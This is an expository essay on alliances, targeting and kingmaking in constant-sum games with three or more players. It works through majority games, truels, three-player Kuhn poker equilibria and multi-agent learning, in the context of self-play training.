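# Alliances, targeting and kingmaking among copies of one policy in constant-sum games with three or more players

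## What does a fixed total leave open with three or more players?

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total however they play. If that total is zero, the game is zero-sum. Poker among friends is an example, because every chip one player wins is a chip another player loses. When there are only two players, a fixed total makes them pure rivals, since one can gain only what the other loses. With three or more, two players can profit together at a third's expense, and a player with nothing left to win may still determine which of the others wins.

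This old point about parlour games matters in artificial intelligence because of the way developers train programs to play. A seat is a player's position in a game, such as a place in the betting order at poker or a country in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers fight over Europe. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a player observes into a choice of action. Copies are players in different seats that run the same policy with the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Self-play means training a policy on games in which its own copies hold the other seats. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method as a loop in which the training program draws an action for every seat from the current strategy, works out from the result which actions would have done better, and shifts the strategy towards them. Developers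 have used some form of self-play to train well-known programs for six-player poker, four-player Mahjong and seven-player Diplomacy, in some cases after a first stage of imitating human games.

### What two players can count on

A pure strategy picks one action, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several, so that payoffs are averages over many games. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by switching alone, and proves that every finite game has at least one. The definition doesn't limit what two players might gain by switching together.

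For two-player zero-sum games an older result gives much more. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Let the matrix A hold the payoffs to player 1, and let x and y be the mixed strategies of players 1 and 2, so that player 1 earns xᵀAy on average. In the form that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give it, the theorem reads:

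max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = V

On the left, player 1 commits to a mix first and player 2 replies knowing it. On the right, player 2 commits first and player 1 replies. Since the two sides are equal, a player who chooses the right mix loses nothing by revealing it in advance. The number V is the value of the game. In rock-paper-scissors V is zero, and a player who shows each hand a third of the time averages zero against any opponent, even one who knows the mix.

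At an equilibrium, player 2 cannot raise its own payoff by switching strategies. Because the payoffs have a fixed sum, it cannot lower player 1's payoff by switching either, so player 1's equilibrium strategy secures V whatever player 2 does. Equilibria of these games are also what Nash called interchangeable. If player 1 takes its strategy from one equilibrium and player 2 takes its own from another, the combination is also an equilibrium and pays the same.

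A fixed total suits self-play when there are only two players, because two copies of a policy can't change their joint payoff and so have no joint interest to serve. Self-play also has a clear target, which is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Such a strategy won't win as much as possible from a weak player, but Ge and colleagues point out that people stray so far from equilibrium in large games that programs playing close to it often beat them anyway.

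### One equation, two unknowns

If player A gains 3 points in a zero-sum game against B and C, then B and C must have a combined net loss of 3, but the fixed total doesn't determine how that loss is divided. B might lose all 3, or C might, or B might gain 4 while C loses 7. A might also gain nothing while 5 points pass from C to B.

The sociologist Georg Simmel saw the same change between two members and three in human groups at the turn of the twentieth century. In a passage quoted in Colman's *Multi-person cooperative games*, he observed that a pair contains no majority that could outvote the individual, and that a third member makes one possible. Hughes and colleagues make the point using Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every outcome of a zero-sum game is Pareto efficient for all the players together, but it may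 not be for a subset of them, whose members can then all do better at once.

The two-step argument for the equilibrium guarantee fails at the second step. Suppose A, B and C are at an equilibrium and B switches. B cannot gain by switching, so A and C together cannot lose. But A alone can lose heavily, as long as C gains at least as much. If the switch leaves B's own payoff unchanged, B can use it to move payoff from A to C. And if B and C switch together, the equilibrium condition does not limit how much A can lose.

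With three or more players, equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. A game can have several equilibria with payoffs that differ from one to another, and combining strategies from different equilibria may not produce an equilibrium. Equilibria are also harder to find. Efficient algorithms exist for two-player zero-sum games, but computer scientists believe that none exists in general beyond that case.

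In some three-player games, equilibrium does fix how the total is split. Nash analyzed a simplified poker game for three, with only high and low cards and one round of betting, and found exactly one equilibrium. It is worth −0.147 to the player who acts first, −0.096 to the second and 0.243 to the third, who benefits from acting last. These values hold only while each player keeps to its equilibrium strategy, and the calculation doesn't cover two players deviating together.

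### Two majority games

Two three-player games show how differently the split of a fixed total can behave. They are easy to confuse because both give 1/2 to each member of a majority of two and take 1 from the remaining player.

The older one comes from the founding book of game theory. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, gave it the name of the simple majority game of three persons. Each player names one of the other two, and all do so at the same moment. If two players name each other, they get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. If no two players name each other, everybody gets 0. There are eight combinations of choices:

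| A names | B names | C names | Payoffs to A, B, C | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A or B | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | yes |
| C | A or C | A | 1/2, −1, 1/2 | yes |
| B or C | C | B | −1, 1/2, 1/2 | yes |
| B | C | A | 0, 0, 0 | no |
| C | A | B | 0, 0, 0 | no |

In the top row, A and B have named each other, so C loses 1 whichever player it names. A cannot gain by switching to C. It would still earn 1/2 if C had named A, and would drop to 0 if C had named B. Any combination in which two players name each other is therefore an equilibrium. The two circular combinations are unstable, because any player could earn 1/2 by switching to the player who named it.

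There is also a mixed equilibrium in which every player names each of the others half the time. A given player is then in the winning pair with probability 1/2 and left out with probability 1/4, so its average payoff is zero. In a two-player game, the equilibrium strategy would guarantee at least that average, but here the average depends on the other two not coordinating. If they always name each other, the third player loses 1 every time, whatever strategy it uses.

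Ge and colleagues use a different game, the majority vote game, in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, each gets 0. Otherwise the lone dissenter loses 1 and the other two get 1/2 each. The only pure equilibria are everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1. A split vote is unstable because the dissenter can join the majority and go from −1 to 0, which also wipes out the other two players' gain. The games differ because a player can join a majority that has formed around a number, but not a pair whose members have named each other.

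This openness leaves players uncertain about which number to choose. Suppose A has learned the equilibrium in which everybody plays 0, while B and C have learned the one in which everybody plays 1. All three are following equilibrium strategies, but A loses 1 in every game. The two equilibria are conventions, workable patterns of play that hold because the other players follow them too. A can stop losing by observing the others and adapting, but it cannot work out from the rules alone which convention they will follow.

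The Matching game of Hughes and colleagues is the majority vote game with payoffs on a different scale. A unanimous vote gives each player 1/3, and a split vote gives the dissenter 0 and the other two 1/2 each. Subtracting 1/3 from every payoff and multiplying by 3 gives the payoffs of the majority vote game. Neither step changes which choice is best for any player.

### Alliance, targeting and kingmaking

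An alliance is a pattern of play in which some players raise their joint payoff and leave less for the rest, whether or not they have agreed to do so. Allies need not have a common enemy. In Diplomacy, for example, England and France might leave the waters between them empty and use the spare forces elsewhere, England against Germany and France against Italy. Both would grow, leaving the other powers worse off.

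Targeting means that two or more players direct harm at the same other player, whether or not they profit from it. In a four-player war game, A and B might both attack C because C looks weakest. Suppose A and B each lose 1, C loses 4, and D, whom nobody attacked, gains 6. A and B have targeted C without forming an alliance in any useful sense, because their joint payoff fell. This requires a fourth player, because with three players and a fixed total, A and B together gain whatever C loses, so successful targeting by two players is also an alliance.

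Kingmaking is a choice that decides which other player gains, with little or no loss to the chooser. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game called Odd One Out. Each of three players chooses 0 or 1, and a player whose choice differs from both of the others takes the whole prize. (If all three choose alike, they share it.) Suppose A and B choose 0 and C chooses 1, so C wins. If A had chosen 1 instead, B would have won. A gets nothing either way, but its choice determines whether B or C wins. Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a subtler form of this power in a four-card poker game. In some equilibria, the second player can shift winnings from the first to the third without changing its own.

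All three terms describe actions and payoffs, so none of them requires intention or communication. Two players who both run the rule "attack whoever has the fewest armies" will target the same victim without communicating or representing each other as partners. Nash's theory makes the point more formally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had built their account of many-player games around coalitions, whereas Nash assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating. Two players naming each other is still an equilibrium under that assumption, but independence does not explain how the pair forms, which takes some shared history, a convention, or luck.

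### Who holds the other seats

When every seat is a copy of the same policy, the average payoff over all the seats is the total divided by the number of players. This equal share is 1/7, or 14.3%, of the total in Diplomacy, and the policy cannot change it. The average is the same whether the copies in seats 1 and 2 always combine against seat 3 or all the copies treat each other evenly. Individual seats can still receive very different payoffs, and parameter updates in training depend on those individual payoffs. Whether copies in the three-person majority game settle into a fixed pair therefore depends on the learning dynamics, which the fixed total does not determine.

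One of Nash's results is also more relevant than usual when the players are copies. Nash proved that a finite game always has an equilibrium that respects its symmetries, which in a fully symmetric game means one where all the players use the same strategy. Ge and colleagues consider this little help to an individual player, who has no reason to suppose that the others will play that equilibrium. Copies, however, all run the same policy by construction. They can still behave differently, since a policy that observes its seat number can act one way in seat 1 and another in seat 3.

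The incentives change when one player is an outsider, meaning a player that is not a copy of the policy. In the three-person majority game with two copies and one outsider, the copies gain 1 in total if they name each other, but lose 1/2 in total if one of them pairs with the outsider. Their joint payoff is no longer fixed, so an alliance between copies can benefit the policy as a whole while the outsider loses.

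A lone copy among outsiders faces the opposite risk, that the others will team up against it. In the symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is zero. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) compares this with one player's expected payoff when all the others work together. In the majority vote game, if two outsiders always choose the same number, using a coin flip that only they can see, the lone player disagrees with them half the time and loses 1/2 per game on average, whatever it does.

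## How can a player pick the winner at no cost to itself?

Suppose three players in seats 1, 2 and 3 fight with pistols. They take turns firing in seat order, starting again at seat 1 after seat 3, and each shot hits with probability 1/2. On its turn, a player must fire at an opponent. A hit removes the target, and the last survivor wins a prize of 1, so the payoffs always add up to 1. Game theorists call a three-way duel a truel, a word the economist Martin Shubik coined in 1964.

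The calculation is easiest to start from the end, when two players are left. Let p be the probability that the next shooter wins. The shooter wins at once with probability 1/2. After a miss, the opponent becomes the next shooter and wins with probability p. Therefore p = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. The player who shoots second wins with probability 1/3.

With three players, whoever scores the first hit then faces one opponent, who shoots next. The player who scored the hit therefore has a 1/3 chance of winning, whichever opponent it removed, and the remaining opponent has a 2/3 chance. A miss leaves all three in the game and passes the turn. As long as nobody's aim depends on earlier shots, a shooter's choice of target doesn't affect its own chances, so any combination of targeting rules is an equilibrium.

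The choice matters a great deal to the others. Suppose that all three players follow the rule "shoot the lowest-numbered opponent". Seat 1 fires at seat 2, while seats 2 and 3 fire at seat 1. One round can go four ways:

| First hit in the round | Probability | Seat 1 then wins | Seat 2 then wins | Seat 3 then wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 hits seat 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Seat 2 hits seat 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
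| Seat 3 hits seat 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Everybody misses | 1/8 | new round | new round | new round |

Seat 1 collects 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 per round. Dividing by 7/8, the probability that a round contains a hit, gives an overall chance of winning of 4/21. Seat 2 collects 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 per round, so its chance is also 4/21. Seat 3 gets the other 13/21, even though it shoots last, because nobody fires at it while all three players are alive. If the players choose targets at random, each hit leaves every player with a 1/3 chance of winning on average, so every seat wins a third of the time.

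A single player can also change its target while the other two keep to the rule:

| Targeting | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shoots the lowest-numbered opponent | 4/21 | 4/21 | 13/21 |
| Seat 1 shoots seat 3 instead | 4/21 | 12/21 | 5/21 |
| Seat 2 shoots seat 3 instead | 8/21 | 4/21 | 9/21 |
| Seat 3 shoots seat 2 instead | 6/21 | 2/21 | 13/21 |
| Everyone shoots at random | 7/21 | 7/21 | 7/21 |

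Switching does not change a player's own chance of winning, but it lets seat 1 move 8/21 of the prize, more than a third, from seat 3 to seat 2. This is pure kingmaking, and its effect in this game is large. Whoever scores the first hit keeps an expected 1/3 of the prize and gives the other 2/3 to the opponent of its choice.

### Retaliation, skill and grudges

The indifference depends on players forgetting who shot at them. Suppose seat 2 fires at seat 1 if seat 1's last shot was at seat 2, and otherwise fires at seat 3, while seat 3 still picks targets at random. Seat 1 now wins 5/21 of the time if it always fires at seat 2, and 9/21 if it always fires at seat 3, so it has a good reason not to fire at seat 2.

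Seat 2 loses nothing by carrying out the threat, because a hit leaves it with a 1/3 chance of winning whichever opponent it removes. In the resulting equilibrium, seat 1 wins with probability 9/21, seat 2 with probability 11/21 and seat 3 with probability 1/21. Seats 1 and 2 are allied only because of how seat 2 makes a choice that doesn't affect its own payoff.

Players can also avoid retaliation by firing into the air, if the rules allow it. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's observation that an opponent concerned only with survival has no reason to shoot a player who passes.

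Differences in skill break the tie too. Take a player that hits half the time and has just removed one opponent. If the remaining opponent also hits half the time, the player's chance is 1/3, as before. If the remaining opponent hits three times in four, the chance falls to 1/7. The player should therefore aim at the better shot. Kilgour (1971), in *The simultaneous truel*, studied a version in which everyone fires at once and each player cares only about its own survival. In many cases the game has a single equilibrium, and the worst shot is the likeliest to survive it. (When everyone fires at once there may be no survivor at all, so not every truel is constant-sum.)

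When players take turns, from the weakest shot to the strongest, *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* finds two possible equilibria, depending on how accurate the players are. In both, the two stronger players aim at each other. The weakest either shoots at the strongest too or fires into the air and waits. But accuracy does not always determine the outcome. Kilgour (1977), in *Equilibrium points of Infinite Sequential Truels*, allowed only strategies that ignore the history of the game, and found that some truels have several equilibria and others may have none. When strategies depend on history, the strongest player is even the most likely to survive in some truels, because the two stronger players hold their fire until the weakest has to pick a target.

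Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, instead made every player a perfect shot, which brings the ties back. In a one-round truel where players fire in turn, if nobody has fired before player 3's turn, player 3 will survive whatever it does and can remove either opponent. To break the tie, they gave each player an "antagonist", the opponent it would rather see dead. This preference matters to a player only after its own survival and having as few surviving opponents as possible.

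Player 3 loses nothing by following its dislike when it chooses between targets, but the other players can predict that choice, so the dislike determines whether player 3 lives to make it. Suppose that players 1 and 2 are each other's antagonists. If player 3 dislikes player 2, player 2 foresees the shot and kills player 3 first, and players 1 and 2 both survive. If player 3 dislikes player 1 instead, player 1 expects to die whatever it does, so it uses its one shot on player 2, its antagonist. Player 3 then kills player 1 and is the only survivor.

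Over two or more rounds, exactly one player always survives, a result that Bossert and colleagues take from earlier work by Kilgour and Brams. A player survives if it is neither opponent's antagonist. If the dislikes run in a circle, the survivor depends on the circle's direction and, in one direction, also on whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

In the truel, somebody has to set up the tie by making the players equally good or perfect, but in poker a tie can arise without anybody planning it. Three-player Kuhn poker is the four-card game from the previous section in which the second player can shift winnings from the first to the third. The cards are numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. Player 1 may check, which means staying in without adding a chip, or bet one more chip. If player 1 checks, player 2 has the same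 choice, and if player 2 also checks, so does player 3. Once somebody has bet, each of the others must call by adding a chip or fold and give up the pot. There are no raises, and the highest card among the players who have not folded wins.

A full set of strategies has 48 probabilities, because each of the three players can hold any of four cards in four betting situations. Szafron and colleagues show that 21 of these have obvious values in any equilibrium that uses them, such as always calling with a 4 and never calling with a 1. To find the rest, they ran counterfactual regret minimization, a self-play algorithm, from different random starting points. They found a pattern in the solutions and proved that every member of the resulting family is an equilibrium. They left open whether the game has other equilibria.

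In every member of the family, player 1 begins by checking. Player 2 may then bluff, meaning that it bets with a 1 or a 2. It can do so up to a quarter of the time with each card, within limits that depend on player 3's strategy. To go with these bluffs, it bets its 4 with a probability equal to twice the sum of the two bluffing probabilities. At one end of the range, player 2 never makes the first bet. At the other, it bets every 4 and a quarter of its 1s and 2s. Let β be the larger of the two bluffing probabilities. The average payoffs in chips per hand are:

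| Player | Formula | β = 0 | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −(1/2 + β)/24 | −0.0208 | −0.0313 |
| 2 | −1/48 | −0.0208 | −0.0208 |
| 3 | (1 + β)/24 | 0.0417 | 0.0521 |

Player 2 can therefore move up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3. This is small in a game with one-chip bets, but it raises player 1's losses by half and player 3's profit by a quarter. Player 1 can't prevent this, because it has no freedom in its own strategy that affects the payoffs. There is a limit to how often player 2 can bluff, however. For example, if player 3 never bluffs with a 1 and player 2 bluffs with a 2 more than a quarter of the time, player 1 can gain by calling some of player 3's bets with a 3, so the strategies are no longer in equilibrium.

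Player 2's choice doesn't hurt player 2 only if its strategy is compatible with player 3's. Suppose player 2 bluffs with the 1 a quarter of the time and never with the 2, and takes the rest of its strategy from an equilibrium in which player 3 bluffs with the 1 half the time. If player 3 instead never bluffs with the 1, the two strategies don't form an equilibrium, even though each belongs to the family. Player 3 still earns 0.0521 chips, but the extra profit now comes from player 2, which loses 0.0313 while player 1 loses only 0.0208.

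For this reason Szafron and colleagues recommend the strategies in the family with the best worst case, assuming everybody plays some strategy from the family. Player 2 should bluff equally often with the 1 and the 2, which guarantees it −1/48. Player 3 should never bluff with a 1 after two checks, which guarantees it at least 1/24. This advice is sensible for each player's own payoff, but it doesn't prevent kingmaking, because player 2 can bluff equally often with both cards at any rate from zero to a quarter, and all of these rates are equally safe for it.

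In *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) tested both ends of the recommended range against ten programs from a university class. They played every group of three programs in all six seating orders, with the same cards, in matches of 3,000 hands. The equilibrium program came first with both settings, and its score was the same to two decimal places. The runner-up scored about a tenth less. The opponents' totals also barely changed, but these totals would not show most of a transfer between seats, because every program sat equally often in the seat that loses and the seat that gains.

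### Smaller poker games, and several equilibria at once

*Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) shows that this freedom can depend on the size of the starting pot, which in standard three-player Kuhn poker is 3 chips, one from each player. The paper begins with a shorter game in which players 1 and 2 must check and only player 3 may bet. The cards here are ace, king, queen and jack. With a pot of exactly 5 chips, player 3 can shift profit between players 1 and 2 by varying how often it bluffs. Up to 1/120 of a chip moves from player 1 to player 2, while player 3's own profit stays at 1/12 of a chip. With pots above about 6.77 chips, player 1 can shift profit from player 2 to player 3 by sometimes calling with a queen. At most other pot sizes, no player has this freedom.

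If the same three people keep playing and rotate their seats, they can trade free transfers. Two players can favour each other whenever one is able to help the other at no cost. With a pot of 5, player 3 would bluff less to help an ally in seat 1 and more to help one in seat 2. Billingham also shows how the victim can respond. If player 3 is helping player 2, player 1 can call with a king, which moves profit from player 3 to player 2 without reducing its own. Depending on how player 3 bluffs, player 1 can also hurt player 2 by calling with a queen, although this lowers its own profit. The victim will also sit in seat 3 for a third of the hands, and can then choose which of the allies to favour.

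Billingham then restricted the short game further, so that each player has only one real decision. Above the same pot size of 6.77, this game has three separate equilibria. Somebody has to call player 3's bets often enough to keep its bluffing in check, and calling is a burden that players 1 and 2 would each prefer to leave to the other. With a pot of 8 the average profits are:

| Who catches the bluffs | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
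|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2, with a queen | −0.0556 | −0.0556 | 0.1111 |
| Player 1, with a king | −0.0625 | −0.0486 | 0.1111 |
| Both, some of the time | −0.0625 | −0.0500 | 0.1125 |

Player 3 earns the same in the first two rows, so it doesn't matter to player 3 which opponent calls its bets. Players 1 and 2 prefer different rows. For pots above 7, if each of them picks the equilibrium strategy with the highest worst-case payoff for itself, both fold, and player 3 can bluff more and profit at their expense.

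*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2018) studies a second variant, which restores the full betting order but makes the jack useless, since its holder must check or fold. This simplification allowed Billingham to find every equilibrium. Three ranges of pot size have three equilibria each. At pots of exactly 3, 3.5 and 5, one player can shift payoff between the other two without changing its own. At 3, player 2 has this power, and the payoffs match those Szafron and colleagues found. At 3.5, player 2 still has it, but betting aces more often now helps player 1 instead of player 3. At 5, player 1 has it and can choose between players 2 and 3.

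So exact kingmaking in poker seems to be partly a coincidence of the pot size. The usual one-chip ante produces a pot at which the second player is exactly indifferent, and in this variant a slightly different pot would remove the tie. In the short game, however, player 1 has this power at every pot size above 6.77, which is evidence against dismissing exact kingmaking altogether.

### Ties in game-tree search

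This can happen even without hidden cards or mixed strategies. In games where everybody can see everything, programs often choose a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. The standard method for three or more players, called maxⁿ, gives every final position a list of scores, one per player. It then works backwards, assuming that the player to move always picks the branch with the highest score for itself.

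*Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) gives an example in a small game tree. Player 1 has three moves, and player 2 replies. If player 2 makes its best reply, player 1 scores 1 after the first move and 3 after the second. After the third, player 2 can choose between the outcomes (6, 4, 0) and (1, 4, 5). Player 2 gets 4 either way, but its choice moves 5 points between players 1 and 3. Programmers usually have maxⁿ take the leftmost branch in a tie, so the search values the third move at 6 for player 1 and selects it. If player 2 breaks the tie the other way, player 1 gets 1, when it could have had 3 from the second move.

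The tie is the same phenomenon as player 2's bluffing in Kuhn poker, but here the order in which a programmer listed the moves decides which player benefits. Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy, soft-maxⁿ, keeps every outcome that a player might reasonably choose and passes them all up the tree. Player 1 can then see that the third move may bring 6 or 1. Whether to choose that move depends on player 1's attitude to risk, because it has a higher average payoff (3.5 against 3) but a lower minimum.

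They tested soft-maxⁿ on a three-player version of the card game Spades, with all cards visible. Each player bids a number of tricks and tries to win at least that many, but winning too many extra tricks eventually brings a penalty. A cautious program tried to avoid extra tricks, while another tried to win as many as possible. Avoiding them is the better plan, and the cautious program won 74.7% of its games when both programs had a correct model of the other. It won only 44.0% when each wrongly assumed that the other shared its own aims. With soft-maxⁿ, which assumed only that opponents aim to make their bids, it won 53.5%. *ProbMaxn* (Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2006) later presented a method that assigns probabilities to different kinds of opponent, which did better still against unknown opponents.

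Sturtevant and Bowling also point out that observation alone cannot generally separate indifference from preference, because any choice can be explained as the way a player happens to break ties between outcomes it values equally. In a further experiment, one type of player tried first to make its own bid and then, where it had a choice, to make its opponents miss theirs. An observing program that began with three candidate types could rule out this type in only 51 of 900 hands, about half as often as it ruled out either of the others.

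### What a learner can find out from its own payoff

Many learning programs change a policy in whatever direction raises its payoff, but an indifferent player has no such direction. In the Kuhn equilibria where player 3 never bluffs with a 1, the slope of player 2's payoff with respect to how often it bluffs with a 2 is zero, while player 1's is −1/24 and player 3's is +1/24. Player 2 therefore cannot learn from its average winnings whether to favour player 1 or player 3, however long it plays. Likewise, in the truel, a player cannot learn from its own wins and losses which opponent to shoot, provided nobody retaliates.

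Learning still affects such a choice. A program estimates the slope from a limited number of games, so chance puts the estimate a little above or below zero. These errors cancel on average, but each one moves the policy, and the moves can add up to a lasting preference that the player's payoff doesn't support. The policy's starting values also matter, because the true slope is zero and so doesn't correct them.

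Billingham's learning models show a related effect in games with more than one equilibrium. In the short game, where each player makes one decision, all three players continuously adjusted their strategies to raise their own profits. Their play never settled and instead circled either the equilibrium in which player 2 catches the bluffs or the one in which player 1 does, depending on the starting strategies. No equilibrium was stable in the longer variant either, but the players' profits over time came close to those of one of the equilibria.

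Exact indifference is also easy to disturb. Player 2's slope in Kuhn poker is zero only if it never calls with a 2 after two checks, a bet by player 3 and a fold by player 1. If it sometimes makes that losing call, bluffing with the 2 earlier becomes slightly profitable because the bluff avoids that situation. A mistake in one part of a strategy can thus shift a choice the player would otherwise be indifferent about. When every seat uses the same parameters, an update from another seat's payoff can also shift that choice.

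## Do separate learners form alliances?

Independent learners each have their own parameters and update them only from their own payoffs, so any alliance among them has to benefit each member individually. This makes them the natural baseline for judging the effect of sharing parameters. Experiments and simple calculations suggest that such learners can settle into an alliance that no member gains by leaving. They usually fail to form one when each member could gain by betraying the other, or when cooperating is risky because the other might not cooperate.

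### The alliance dilemma

If one player in a three-player game follows a fixed policy, the other two face a two-player game in which their combined payoff can vary. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma if the two-player game is a social dilemma, meaning that each player's own incentives can lead both away from a result they would both prefer.

Each of the two can cooperate or defect. Let R be a player's payoff if both cooperate and P its payoff if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

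1. R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
3. T > R, which gives a player a motive of greed to defect, or P > S, which gives it a motive of fear.

The dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S also holds, meaning that the pair earns more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

Hughes and colleagues estimated how common these dilemmas are by generating 1,000 random games in which three players each choose 0 or 1 and divide a prize of 1. If all three make the same choice, each gets 1/3. A player who alone chooses 1 gets p, and a player who alone chooses 0 gets q. In either case, the other two split the rest equally. For each game, they tried eleven fixed policies for the third player, from never choosing 0 to always choosing it. They found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games and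 a strict one in 12%. Dilemmas were more common when the third player's policy was closer to deterministic.

One can also solve the conditions by hand. If p and q are both above 1/3, standing alone gives a higher payoff than agreeing, and the pair faces a dilemma of greed that is never strict. If both are below 1/3, the pair faces a strict dilemma that always involves fear. If one is above 1/3 and the other below, there is no dilemma. With p and q spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first case covers 4/9 of all games and the second 1/9, which fits the simulation. The calculation shows that the 12% is a share of all games, although the paper's wording suggests a share of the games with a dilemma. In this family of games, the first kind of alliance, which tempts its members to cheat, is four times as common as the second.

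### Two small games against a stubborn player

Matching, the rescaled majority vote game, has p = q = 0, and Odd One Out has p = q = 1. Suppose the third player always chooses 0. In Matching, the other two cooperate by both choosing 1, so the third player is outvoted and gets nothing. In Odd One Out, they cooperate by both choosing 0, which at least stops the third player from taking the whole prize.

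| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Both defect (P) | Defect alone (T) | Cooperate alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Odd One Out | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Matching, let y be the probability that a player's partner cooperates. Cooperating then earns y/2, while defecting earns y/2 + (1 − y)/3. Defecting is better unless the partner is certain to cooperate, so a learner that follows the slope of its own payoff moves towards defection. Hughes and colleagues found this in their simulations. Unless the two learners began at the alliance, they ended up choosing 0 with the third player, and each earned 1/3 instead of a possible 1/2.

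In Matching, a player whose partner is certain to cooperate gets 1/2 whichever action it picks. Its choice only decides whether the partner or the third player gets nothing, which makes it a kingmaker as described in the previous section. The player therefore gains nothing by cooperating rather than defecting, and the slightest doubt about its partner makes defection the better choice.

In Odd One Out, the motive to defect is greed. If the partner cooperates with probability y, defecting earns y and cooperating earns only y/3. Both learners therefore drift towards always defecting, which gives the stubborn player the entire prize. If each instead cooperated with probability m, their joint payoff would be 2m²/3 + 2m(1 − m), which is highest at m = 3/4, where each earns 3/8. They could average 1/2 each by taking turns at being the odd one out. In simulations, small differences in starting policies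 or learning rates led to very different learning trajectories.

When the third player learns too, Odd One Out becomes a game of kingmaking. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first two players choose 0. The slope of the third player's payoff with respect to its own probability of choosing 0 is then 2(1 − x − y)/3. Learning can stay at the point where every player chooses 0 and 1 with equal probability, but any small disturbance moves it away from there. One player ends up always choosing 0, another always choosing 1, and the third joins one of them. The third player is then a kingmaker whose choice doesn't affect its own payoff, since x + y = 1 makes the slope zero. In Matching the corresponding slope is (x + y − 1)/3, so each learner moves towards the number that the others favour, and all three end up choosing the same number.

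### Alliances that hold without enforcement

The three-person majority game gives a more hopeful result for alliances. Let b be the probability that B names A, and c the probability that C names A. The slope of A's payoff with respect to A's probability of naming B is (b − c)/2, so A shifts towards naming whichever player names it more often. A also loses 1 whenever B and C name each other, but A's choice doesn't affect this, so the loss doesn't appear in the slope.

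The same holds for B and C. Each player's slope is half the slope of the probability that some pair forms, so three learners that each follow their own payoff all push this probability up. It is 3/4 when every player mixes equally, and it rises to 1 from almost any starting point. Small initial differences decide who is left out. No player needs to trust another, because A gains by naming a player that already tends to name A.

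An alliance can last in a larger game for the same reason. In the Lemonade Stand game, three players each choose one of twelve places around a circular island on each of 100 days. A stand's payoff is its distance to the nearest stand clockwise plus its distance to the nearest one anticlockwise. The three payoffs add up to 24, so an equal share is 8. If two players, A and B, set up directly opposite each other, they earn 18 between them, and the third gets 6 wherever it goes. The third player can decide how A and B split the 18. For example, if it stands one place away from A, then A gets 7 and B gets 11. Neither ally can gain by moving away.

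*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder) describes two tournaments, in 2009 and 2010 with nine teams each, as a test of how to cooperate and with whom. The players could not communicate. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) presents TeamUP, a learning program for such games that came out ahead of the strategy that won the 2009 tournament.

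TeamUP uses each opponent's recent moves to classify it as a leader, which stays where it is, or a follower, which moves to a best reply to some other player. It then learns how these patterns change when TeamUP itself leads or follows. Extra rewards during learning steer it towards situations where an opponent follows it and away from those where the other two have paired up. The design also makes use of ties, since a player with several equally good replies can choose the one that is best for its partner, which may give the partner a reason to stay where it is.

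This is good evidence that players can find a partner through their moves alone. It is weaker evidence that ordinary learners would do so, because Munoz de Cote and colleagues built the search for an ally into TeamUP's description of the game and into its rewards.

Not every constant-sum game offers an alliance of this sort. *Continuous guts poker and numerical optimization of generalized recursive games* (2022) tested fictitious play, a method in which each player responds to the others' average past behaviour, in a three-player version of the poker game guts. It reports that the players did not reach the coalition strategy, because a member could do better by leaving the coalition.

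### Gifting

Hughes and colleagues designed a longer game, Gifting, in which players can form an alliance but gain by betraying it. Each of the three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. After 15 turns, no player has any chips of its own colour left, and the player holding the most chips wins a prize of 1. Players who tie for first place share the prize.

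If everybody always discards, the game ends in a three-way draw worth 1/3 each. Two players who exchange chips finish ahead of the third and get 1/2 each, but a player who accepts a gift and gives nothing back can win the whole prize. For a single exchange, T = 1, R = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0, so players have reason to discard out of both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). A gift on the last turn cannot be returned, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier turn, so always discarding is an equilibrium from every position in the game.

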